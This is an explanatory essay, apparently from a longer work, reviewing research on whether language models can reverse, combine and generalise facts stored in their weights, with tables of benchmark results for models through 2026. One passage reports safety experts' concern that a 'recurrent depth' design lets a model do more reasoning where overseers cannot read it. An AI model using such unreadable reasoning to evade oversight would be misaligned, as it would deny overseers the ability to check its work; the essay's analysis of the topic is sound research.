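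The table shows the model's accuracy on new people after it was trained on examples about 50,000 others. In the last column, the model wrote down the facts it needed, such as "October" or "Communications; Music", before answering.

| Task | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people was born later in the year? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
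| Which of two people studied the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much do the two luckiness scores differ? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The first row shows that a model can look up a fact and use it in one forward pass, but this takes a lot of training. After 10,000 examples, the model was still only 76 per cent accurate at sorting months into even and odd, though there are just 12 months. In a larger version of the experiment, the model was barely above chance at comparing subjects even after 2.5 million examples. Training with written steps did not help when the model had to answer without them.

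The difficulty is specific to facts stored in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the question was even without writing down the sum. But they also asked it which of two celebrities was born earlier, choosing people whose birth dates it could state almost without error. It was right 71.1 per cent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 per cent for those born between 1900 and 1910.

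Searching in reverse was even harder. When models were given all six facts about a person and asked for just the first name, their accuracy was near zero, even with five shuffled biographies per person and practice questions mixed into the original training. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name. GPT-4 had the same trouble with *Pride and Prejudice*, which must have appeared many times in its training data. Given a sentence from the book, it produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time.

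Writing out the steps lets a model compare facts, but it does little for reverse search, because the first step would be to write the name that the model cannot find. A model can get around this when the data provide another way to reach the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li observed GPT-4 finding the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because Bible texts on the internet print verse numbers both before and after the verses. A model that had to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could similarly list famous actors and recall each one's mother, but it would need some reason to put Tom Cruise on the list.

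Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that these weaknesses are inherent to generative language models and that greater scale will not easily fix them, which goes further than their evidence supports. They used small models in their controlled experiments and last tested commercial models in May 2024, several generations ago. Newer models are trained on more text, in which more facts appear in both orders, and many reason in writing by default. Both changes should raise scores on questions about celebrities without changing what a network learns from a single sentence. The Tom Cruise question is now useless as a test because articles about the reversal curse print it with its answer.

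### Bringing the original text back

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that reversals and codebooks pose the same problem, because training stores a fact in a form that suits the task at hand. Their remedy is to put the original text back into the context when a later task needs it. They compare this to episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which in animals depends largely on the hippocampus.

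To test this, they gave a model several past documents alongside each task, in both training and testing. At least one document was relevant, and most of the others were distractors. With these documents, the model solved the held-out reversals and codebook pairs on which the ordinary model had scored close to zero. Irrelevant extra documents gave no such benefit.

They also tested an artificial agent in mazes that each held 20 objects. During training, 15 served as goals, and the agent only passed the other five. Access to past episodes made it better at finding those five, but it was still far worse at this than at reaching the goals it had practised.

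Retrieving the right document does not help a model much until it has learned how to use a document in its context. The training data for the reversal task included some documents in which a fact and its reversal appeared together, so the model could learn to infer one from the other within a single text. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, the model with retrieval scored only about 12 per cent on the held-out reversals. It scored about 6 per cent in the equivalent version of the codebook task.

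The larger limitation is that the experimenters chose the relevant document. For "Who taught Aristotle?", a search for "Aristotle" might have found it. But when two related documents share no obvious words, a system has to recognise the connection before it can retrieve them, and this is a large part of what critics say networks cannot do. Retrieval also doesn't change the stored facts, so the model still cannot answer without the document.

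### Rewriting the training text

The alternative is to add the missing forms to the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest version in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They train a model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improves performance on reversal tasks but doubles the number of tokens to process, and it doesn't help the model infer anything that takes more than reversing a fact.

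Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, give a model a statement and prompt it to write others that follow from it or contradict it. The model then estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the procedure selects the most probable set that contains no contradictions. If the first statement comes from a trusted source, the procedure keeps the statements that agree with it. They then fine-tune the model on the selected statements. The method exploits the gap between the two settings, since the model reasons with the statement in its context and the training puts the conclusions into its weights.

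For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this method raised accuracy on reversed facts about celebrities and their parents from 2.2 to 48.3 per cent, but lowered accuracy in the original direction from 95.3 to 87.9 per cent. The gains were much smaller for sentences pairing a person with a description, where the reversed score rose from 3.7 to 10.7 per cent in one direction and from 3.0 to 15.7 per cent in the other. The prompt asked for implications in general, and presumably the model did not always produce the reversal. Akyürek and colleagues generated only implications one step removed from each statement, and they warn that the method may reinforce a model's existing errors.

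The method can also start from statements that the model wrote itself, with no outside information. This raised the model's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent. When given two similar claims, only one of which was true, the model called both true 19.2 per cent of the time, down from 34.4 per cent. Working through the implications therefore lets a model use some of the information it already has but had failed to use.

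Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 complete articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their procedure, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write a passage about how each pair and each group of three are related in it. The output came to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much as the source, because even a document with 20 such items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

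They then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on these passages and tested it with multiple-choice questions about the documents, which it could not consult. Accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse than before. Training on plain paraphrases helped, but adding more of them soon brought smaller gains, a result that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also reports. Without this extra training, the model reached 60.4 per cent when a search system fetched relevant passages for it, so training on the rewritten corpus gave 80 per cent of the gain that the search system did. Combining the training with the search system gave 62.6 per cent.

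The models in this test could write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so the improvement does not show that they could combine the new facts in a single pass. GPT-4 wrote the passages, and it is a much stronger model than the one that learned from them.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model devise its own ways to study a text and then trained it on the resulting material. A model with 8 billion weights taught this way correctly answered 66 per cent of a set of short factual questions based on Wikipedia and 26 per cent of a set about company finances. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sources gave about 16 and 10 per cent. Learning each document takes more computation with this method because the model must first generate the study material.

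In their fine-tuning study, Lampinen and colleagues had a model rewrite the training data in two ways. In the narrow form, the model rephrased and reversed one sentence at a time. In the broad form, it had the whole training set in its context and wrote down what followed from one document in light of all the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these additions often worked better than even having the original documents in the context. The broad form comes closest to what critics ask for, because the model looks for links across all of its material. But this requires the whole training set to fit into the context, and modern training sets, with trillions of tokens, are too large.

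All these methods also require a person or model to decide in advance which consequences are worth writing down. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues count it as an advantage of retrieval that this decision can wait until a question arrives.

### One connected fact or several separate ones

A model that passes a reversal test after such training may have connected the two directions or may have learned a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to determine which. They studied two kinds of training that overcome the reversal curse by hiding words and having the model restore them. They used one to train BERT, an older type of model that uses the text on both sides of a gap. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model was given a sentence with gaps and then had to predict the complete sentence.

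On the invented celebrities, BERT reached 86.4 per cent on reversed questions and the left-to-right model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, reached 45.0. When the researchers repeated the training with one change, never hiding the first name in a fact, both scores fell to zero. So the models learned to go from B to A only if they had practised filling in A when B was visible. They could apply this practice to questions in a new form, since no training sentence about these celebrities had put B first, but they needed to practise each fact separately in that direction.

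Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity just before it answered the forward question with its activity just before it answered the reversed one. The two patterns were no more alike than the patterns for unrelated facts, though they should have been if both answers drew on one shared record. The researchers then looked for a consistent shift in activity from any fact to its reversal. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier could not distinguish the shift between a fact and its reversal from the shift between two unrelated facts. They conclude that both models behave as if they had stored two entries.

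This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Just before answering, a network is preparing to produce a particular word. The two questions call for different words, so the activity would differ somewhat even if both answers came from one record. The classifier was also limited to detecting simple, linear relationships, as the researchers acknowledge.

Yang and colleagues explain the success of EntiGraph without assuming any integration either. In their mathematical model, knowledge is a table with a row and a column for every entity, and a cell contains 1 if the model knows how the two entities are related. Training on the source fills the cells for pairs that the source relates directly. If it relates A to B and B to C, the cell for A and C stays empty. Each synthetic passage picks a pair at random and, if a chain of known relations connects them, fills the cells linking the first entity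 to every other one on the chain. After t passages, the share of filled cells is approximately

p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t)

Here p is the share of pairs filled at the start, C sets how much the chains can add, and μ(k) is the proportion of pairs that fill at the rate a(k). Growth is fast at first, then slows, and stops once every reachable pair is filled. The formula closely fits the measured accuracy of Llama 3 up to 455 million tokens. In this account, the student only memorises, and the writer of the passages makes all the inferences. But a formula with this many adjustable quantities could fit many rising curves, so the fit does not prove the account right.

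A single example weakly suggests that the student did more. After further fine-tuning to follow instructions, it could compare one writer's article on American dentistry with his article on the film *Fight Club*, although no synthetic passage had drawn on both. But it could have recalled one article first and then the other as it wrote its answer.

A stronger test is to change a fact after the model has learned it. If the model stores the forward and reversed forms as one fact, correcting one should correct the other. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers edited facts directly in a model's weights and found that the reversed forms did not change. Akyürek and colleagues tested whether models also update other facts that follow from a change. For example, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister should also give a new answer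 about the prime minister's wife. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten such changes, Llama 2 correctly answered 0.7 per cent of questions about their consequences. When it also trained on consequences it had generated itself, the best version reached 41.7 per cent. With 1,000 changes, the best score was 15.4 per cent.

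## Can it combine two facts it learned separately?

Nikola Tesla died at age 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. A model that has learned both facts has the information needed to answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" This is a two-hop question, and 86 is its bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. If the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, it can write "86" before naming the element, but if it has to name the element immediately, it must find 86 and use it within one forward pass.

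### The route through the layers

Language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. For every token, each layer receives a long list of numbers, adds to their values and passes the list to the next layer. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, which seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge, adds information associated with what the list already represents.

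In an idealised model with 32 layers, the Tesla question might go as follows:

1. By layer 5, the network has combined the name with the words around it, so the numbers at that point in the text stand for the inventor's age at death.
2. In layer 12, the feed-forward part supplies the age, 86.
3. In layer 16, attention carries the 86 to the end of the question, along with the request for an element.
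4. In layer 22, the feed-forward part responds to "element number 86" with radon.
5. The remaining layers turn this into a high probability for the word "radon".

Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the network stored the fact that element 86 is radon only in layer 5, it could still answer "What element has atomic number 86?", because the number is in the question and is therefore available at layer 5. In the Tesla question, the network doesn't produce the 86 until layer 12, when layer 5 has already run. It therefore can't use a fact stored only in the early layers for the second hop.

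Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would happen to be in the right order. Extra copies improve the odds. If the network kept m copies of every fact, each in a random layer, the chance that some copy of the first fact lay below some copy of the second would be (ignoring ties)

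1 − (m!)² / (2m)!

One copy gives 50 per cent, two give 83 per cent and three give 95 per cent. But training won't necessarily produce extra copies, because one copy in any layer is enough to predict "radon" after "element 86 is". A second copy in a later layer lowers the loss only if other training text requires the same fact after the network has had to work out the 86 itself.

### Signs of the bridge entity inside real models

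In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues looked inside language models for signs that the models work out the bridge entity and then use it. Balesni and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive because performance varied a lot from one subject to another. They also cite a follow-up by Biran and colleagues, who found that a model had often worked out the bridge entity but that its later layers did not use it. We would expect this if the second fact were stored only in layers before the one where the model works out the bridge entity.

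A bridge entity that researchers can read out of a network might still play no part in the answer. To test this, researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and replaced its internal features for "Texas" with those for "California". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that the model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital. Claude also had shortcut circuits running alongside the two-step ones, so both could contribute to a correct answer.

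The steps don't always occur in the same order as in the Tesla example. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the real world and found that the final answer can become readable in a model's internal activity before the bridge entity does, and that this happened more as the number of hops grew. They suggest that the early layers recall many associated facts and that attention in the deeper layers then selects among them. If so, the layer argument is too strict for some questions, because the network can recall the right answer by loose association before it has worked out the intermediate step. This early recall had a greater effect in weaker models.

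A model may also answer correctly without using the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which must appear in many documents about Johansson and is a fair guess for any question about the Olympics. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. According to Balesni and colleagues, this work indicates that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success on such questions.

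### Two invented facts, or one invented and one real

If the facts are invented, a model can't have found the answer in a training document. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of two facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, on both facts of every chain. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, and the two facts in a chain were always in separate documents. To give the models practice in combining facts, the training data also included the two-hop question for 450 of the chains ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without the intermediate step. The other 243 chains were for testing.

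The models recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write down the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance. The two models that allowed a closer look gave the right city about the same low probability as a city from another question, so there was no sign of even partial knowledge.

The researchers then tried to remove the layer problem. They trained the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 while freezing the rest, and the second fact into layers 12 to 24. This put every pair in the right order, but the model still performed close to chance. Adding a training signal that pushed layer 10 to represent the bridge entity did not help either, because the model learned to do this only for the chains it had practised and not for new ones.

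Two-hop questions were easier to answer when both facts appeared in the same text. Llama 3 answered some without written steps if both facts had been in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. The same-document result is weak evidence that the model combined the facts, because a document that mentions Russ and, a little later, Showing trains it to expect Showing after Russ. The model may have learned that link as a third fact.

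The clearest success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. No document could have linked her to the answer, Martin Odersky. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing out any steps. It knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it would have scored around 65 per cent if it had combined them perfectly. Its actual score was roughly a third of that, which is enough to show that the model can join two separately learned facts in a single pass.

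### Combination that arrives long after memorisation

Experiments on small networks trained from scratch offer a likely explanation for why one real fact made such a difference, because researchers can control all of their training data. In 2024 Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts and on some of the two-hop conclusions that follow from them. The networks soon memorised the training examples but only much later began to get new combinations right, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising called grokking. Still, they failed completely at combining facts that had never been part of any combination during training.

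Two later studies repeated this design. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 invented items and 40,000 facts, each linking one item to another by one of 200 relations. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop conclusions built from 95 per cent of the facts. An ordinary transformer eventually drew correct new two-hop conclusions from that 95 per cent. It never managed this with the remaining 5 per cent, however long it trained, although it had learned each of those facts and could often identify the bridge entity.

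Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two hops in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. In the table, a fact is practised if it appeared in combinations during training and unpractised if it appeared only by itself.

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement, later still |
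| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |

In the end, only the second fact matters. To see why, the researchers traced the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts, through their eight-layer network and found that its representation had formed by layer 5. They then replaced that representation with one produced by a different fact that led to the same entity. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, so recalling the first fact produced a general representation of the entity that later layers could use.

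The failure arose above layer 5. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to convert it into an output. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presenting each one as the network's own internal numbers instead of as words. This training included no two-hop examples, yet it largely fixed the network's performance on the failing combinations. This is the best evidence for double storage, because the training had added a second copy of each fact higher up, in a form the upper layers could use.

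Another repair, the looped or recurrent-depth transformer, makes the second copy unnecessary by running the text through the same layers several times before producing a token. If a fact is stored in the second of four layers, the network reaches it at step 2 and again at step 6, after the first hop is complete. In experiments by Kohli and colleagues, a four-layer network failed on the unpractised facts when it ran its layers once. It learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes over the training data when it ran the layers twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran them four times. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, never learned to combine them, so the gain came from reusing the weights, not from extra depth. Looped networks could also handle longer chains than any in their training data when they ran for more rounds, though too many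 rounds made their answers worse.

The codebook experiment left open whether a network must practise using each fact in a new way or can learn to do so by practising with other facts. In these experiments, an ordinary transformer had to practise with the second fact itself, but a looped transformer needed practice only with other facts. This suggests that the ordinary transformer's difficulty comes partly from its design and is not inevitable when a network learns from examples. The networks were tiny and their data artificial, so large models may behave differently.

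### Why real facts combine more easily than new ones

The experiments on Llama 3 fit the table above. The model failed when both facts were invented. The second fact, such as Hay's birthplace, had never been part of any combination, because nobody had written about it indirectly. When only the first fact was invented, the model partly succeeded, because the second was well known, such as who created Scala, and pretraining text often refers to well-known things indirectly. For example, a passage about the country where a certain company began may go on to name the country's capital, and to predict that word, the network must work out the country and then use it. After enough such passages, facts about the country should be available in the upper layers as well.

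If this explanation is right, and practice as a second hop is what counts, models should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one. That was not tested, because the invented fact came first in all 17 sets. Balesni and colleagues conclude more broadly that models can combine two facts as long as one of them is natural.

Their explanation is that the model may represent the bridge entity differently in the two facts. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it receives "Hay" as an input. If the two representations don't match, the model may be unable to use the result of the first lookup to start the second. This would explain why putting the facts in the right layers did not help, since the upper layers had learned to respond to a name printed in the question but in the test received one the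 network had worked out internally. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) offers some support. In very simple one-layer models, adding examples in which the bridge entity is both input and output helped the models link the first item to the final answer.

Variety could also matter, because a well-known fact appears in far more settings than 30 phrasings of one question can provide. Wang and colleagues also found that networks learn to combine facts only when the training data contain enough two-hop conclusions for each single fact. In the fine-tuning experiment, each bridge entity took part in two facts and at most one conclusion, which may have been too few conclusions for the model to learn to combine facts.

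### What large models can do without writing

By January 2026 the strongest models had become moderately good at combining real facts. The table gives results for questions that chain facts such as ages at death, atomic numbers, prize winners and the order in which US states joined the union. The links are so arbitrary that few of the questions can have appeared anywhere with their answers, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

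| Model, answering at once | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Progress was also uneven, since Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 knew 99.7 per cent of the single facts and answered 96.8 per cent of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge was not the reason for the failures.

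The number of layers was not the whole reason either. When the prompt gave all the facts in tables and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 immediately answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than three-quarters of the four-hop questions. One pass therefore had enough layers for four lookups in the context, but retrieving facts from the weights in the right order was harder.

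Smaller models struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 per cent. Even after training on a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion weights did noticeably better, at about 50 per cent, and this advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu concludes that models develop this ability late in general-purpose training, which fits the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

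Filler tokens raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table. These are text with no useful content placed between the question and the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions and 18 per cent on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 per cent. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler did not help models released before 2024 but raised Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 per cent on a set of fairly easy competition problems. Repeating the question several times has a similar effect.

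Counting to 300 can help the network find a Nobel laureate. The network processes each filler token through all its layers, and at each token it can look back at the question and do more work. But the experimenter chose the filler in advance, so the network can't write down an intermediate result such as "86" and feed it back in through the first layer. Filler therefore gives the network more parallel attempts without lengthening the chain of steps. Presumably some of those attempts find a usable route to the answer where a single one would miss it.

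Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the test supplied the opening of an answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. The service that ran the model might occasionally have omitted the reasoning from a response. This is unlikely to explain the results, because answers were limited to 20 tokens and hidden reasoning should have kept the model's accuracy above chance at four hops.

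In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao forecast that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. As a test for the start of 2026, he proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The forecast failed, but the question is easier than it looks, because the network can find the two numbers independently and then add them. Gao also proposed a harder question, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The network must compute this sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without, while Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

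OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, goes further. One set of questions is about a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The simplest version names the capital, Belgrade, and each of the others adds one more step before it.

| The question starts from | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
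|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. The questions were new, so memorised answers are unlikely. A model could perhaps guess the inventor from the mention of an airport without identifying the city, but then its accuracy should not have fallen when identifying the city took more steps. The test used a few selected questions, with 20 to 50 attempts at each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

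Looping is one possible cause of Astra's improvement. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes concern that this design would let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra works this way. Pachocki has said only that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even a single repetition would matter if it gave the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, as it did in the small networks. The improvement could also come from better training data or more redundant storage of facts, and outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without access to the model.

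### What written steps change

Writing out the intermediate answer removes both obstacles. Once the model has written "86", the number enters at the first layer, so the model can use it to retrieve the fact about radon from whichever layer stores it. The number also enters as a word, the form it had in the training data. One copy of each fact is then enough, which is why models that performed at chance on the question about Russ's spouse could answer it once they had written her name.

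In such cases, the questions specify which property of Tesla to look up and what to do with the result, so the model can follow those steps without having to work them out.

A model can also combine facts in writing and without writing in the same chain of reasoning. Allen-Zhu points out that if each written step covers two hops instead of one, the same number of steps could take the model through a chain twice as long. A chain of ten facts would then need five written steps instead of ten.

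## Can it find the general rule behind many separate examples?

The question about Tesla and radon depends on two facts, each stated in some document. But the rule behind a large set of examples may not be stated in any document, in which case a network can learn it only by combining the examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots*. A model with this ability infers hidden information from evidence scattered across its training documents, then uses that information in other kinds of tasks, with none of those documents in its context.

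### An unknown city and four other puzzles

The researchers renamed Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance or direction between that city and a known one, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. A single distance only places the city on a circle around Sydney, and it generally takes three distances to locate it. They left out known cities within 2,000 km so that the model could not guess the answer from a near neighbour. They renamed São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos in the same way, with about 5,000 documents for each city, and trained ten models.

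When asked to name the city without written reasoning, the models were right 56 per cent of the time. In a multiple-choice question about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent. The training documents contained only distances and directions, so the models must have connected those numbers to a place they already knew.

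The table summarises all five tasks.

| Task | One training document | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction to a known city | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, poor for more complex ones |
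| Coins | The result of a flip | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but a bias of 0.7 and one of 0.8 left different traces in 22 of 24 models |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Both functions | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% for guessing |

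In the functions task, the model could write a function's definition as a line of Python code, although no training document contained a request for one. This is better evidence that it learned the rule than correct outputs alone, which it could have memorised. There were only 198 inputs, from −99 to 98, and the model saw each one about 13 times for every function. It could define functions such as x + 14, and even x + 883, which can't have appeared often in its earlier training. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

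The model could also work backwards from an output to the input, which seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the two tasks require different knowledge. Once a model has linked a name to "add 14", it can find the input by subtracting 14, which it learned to do in pretraining, but it can't calculate a composer's name from the title *Abyssal Melodies*.

Combining the learned functions was much harder. Even after practice with eight other functions, the models beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when they had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20 points when they had to add or subtract two functions.

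The coin experiments give the clearest evidence that a model can combine information from many documents. A single head is only 1.14 times as likely from a coin with a bias of 0.8 as from one with a bias of 0.7. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to distinguish the two with 90 per cent confidence. They could still tell which coin a model had been trained on by comparing the probabilities that different models assigned to the answer "0.8". This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

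GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. Both models are several generations old, and OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned them differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Why the context did worse this time

Fine-tuning a model on the documents worked better here than putting them in its context, whereas reversals and codebook pairs were easy with the relevant text in context and nearly impossible from the weights. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's context and asked the same questions, without letting it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity puzzles. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

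The comparison favours fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models saw thousands of relevant documents and the researchers chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do. A model that could write out its calculations would probably also do better with the documents in front of it. Even so, the result helps show when the model makes the inference. If GPT-3.5 can't work out the city from 200 distances in one forward pass, it is unlikely to do so by recalling distances from its weights when asked. More likely, it worked out the city during fine-tuning, as thousands of small adjustments to its weights moved it towards a place that fitted the distances.

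Shaki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments with relations such as a < b and b < c. They trained only the lists of numbers that represent the new symbols and left the model's weights unchanged. The models then judged statements such as a < c better than chance, though not consistently across different wordings. The trained lists had an orderly structure, and the analysis indicates that the core of the reasoning happened during training. This would make sense if training had placed the symbols in order along a scale, because the model could then judge a < c from their positions without working through a chain of steps.

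### A new name for an old concept

Sceptics object, as they do in the case of insecure code, that the model already had the concept. GPT-3.5 can discuss the function x − 176 when someone types it. In their account, a meaningless name such as "rkadzu" activates many such concepts slightly and at random before fine-tuning. Each training example then strengthens the connection between the name and whichever concepts predict the right output, and after thousands of examples the name strongly activates "subtract 176". The model could already write the rule down, explain it and invert it, so fine-tuning only had to link the name to the rule.

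On this view, large constants do not make the task a harder test, because a model can represent combinations that were not in its training data, such as a wizard who is also a Martian pirate. The objection also applies to the mixture task, which Treutlein and colleagues designed to remove the names, because its prompts all have the same format and the network could link the concept to that format.

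The researchers agree that such explanations can account for their results, but reply that the models predicted outputs far more reliably than they stated the rule, so learning to predict does not automatically bring the ability to state the rule. A later check supports this reply. Across models and functions, accuracy on inputs outside the training range correlated only weakly, at about 0.16, with success in writing the definition. One model trained on the function 1.75x predicted its outputs accurately within the training range, yet the definitions it wrote included 2x, 3.5x and 1.5x. Its predictions fitted the true function better than they fitted these definitions. That is hard to explain if a single concept produced both the predictions and the definitions, though this closer look covered only one function in one model.

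There is more direct evidence for the sceptics' account inside the network. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* repeats the city and function tasks with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights. The researchers used a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, in this case attached to one layer. They then recorded what the add-on contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions almost all lay along the same line, whatever the text. In effect, fine-tuning had changed the layer's activity h to

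h′ = h + v

where v is a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. The researchers also dispensed with the add-on and trained only v, which they added at the code name. The model could then identify the city or function about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning, or better.

If adding a fixed vector to a frozen network is enough to make it compute distances or multiply by three, the network must already have had the procedures for doing so, because the vector contains none. The researchers therefore propose that training finds an existing representation of the hidden concept and pushes the network's activity towards it.

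They call this hypothesis "fuzzy", with some reason. The vector for a renamed London had little in common with the difference between the network's activity for "London" and its activity for the code name, though the two should be similar if training simply found the model's concept of London. Repeating the training from a different random start also produced a quite different vector each time. Many different vectors can apparently have the same effect, so it is too simple to say that training switches on a single concept.

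Even if the sceptics are right, the network picked one city out of all those it knew, using thousands of documents none of which would have been enough alone, and the strongest version of the critique rules that out. But this kind of induction selects from concepts the network learned in earlier training, and a network that can do it might still be unable to form a new concept. A chain of such steps could perhaps get further if each newly learned link served as a building block for the next, but none of these experiments tested that.

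### How a true rule and a false one spread

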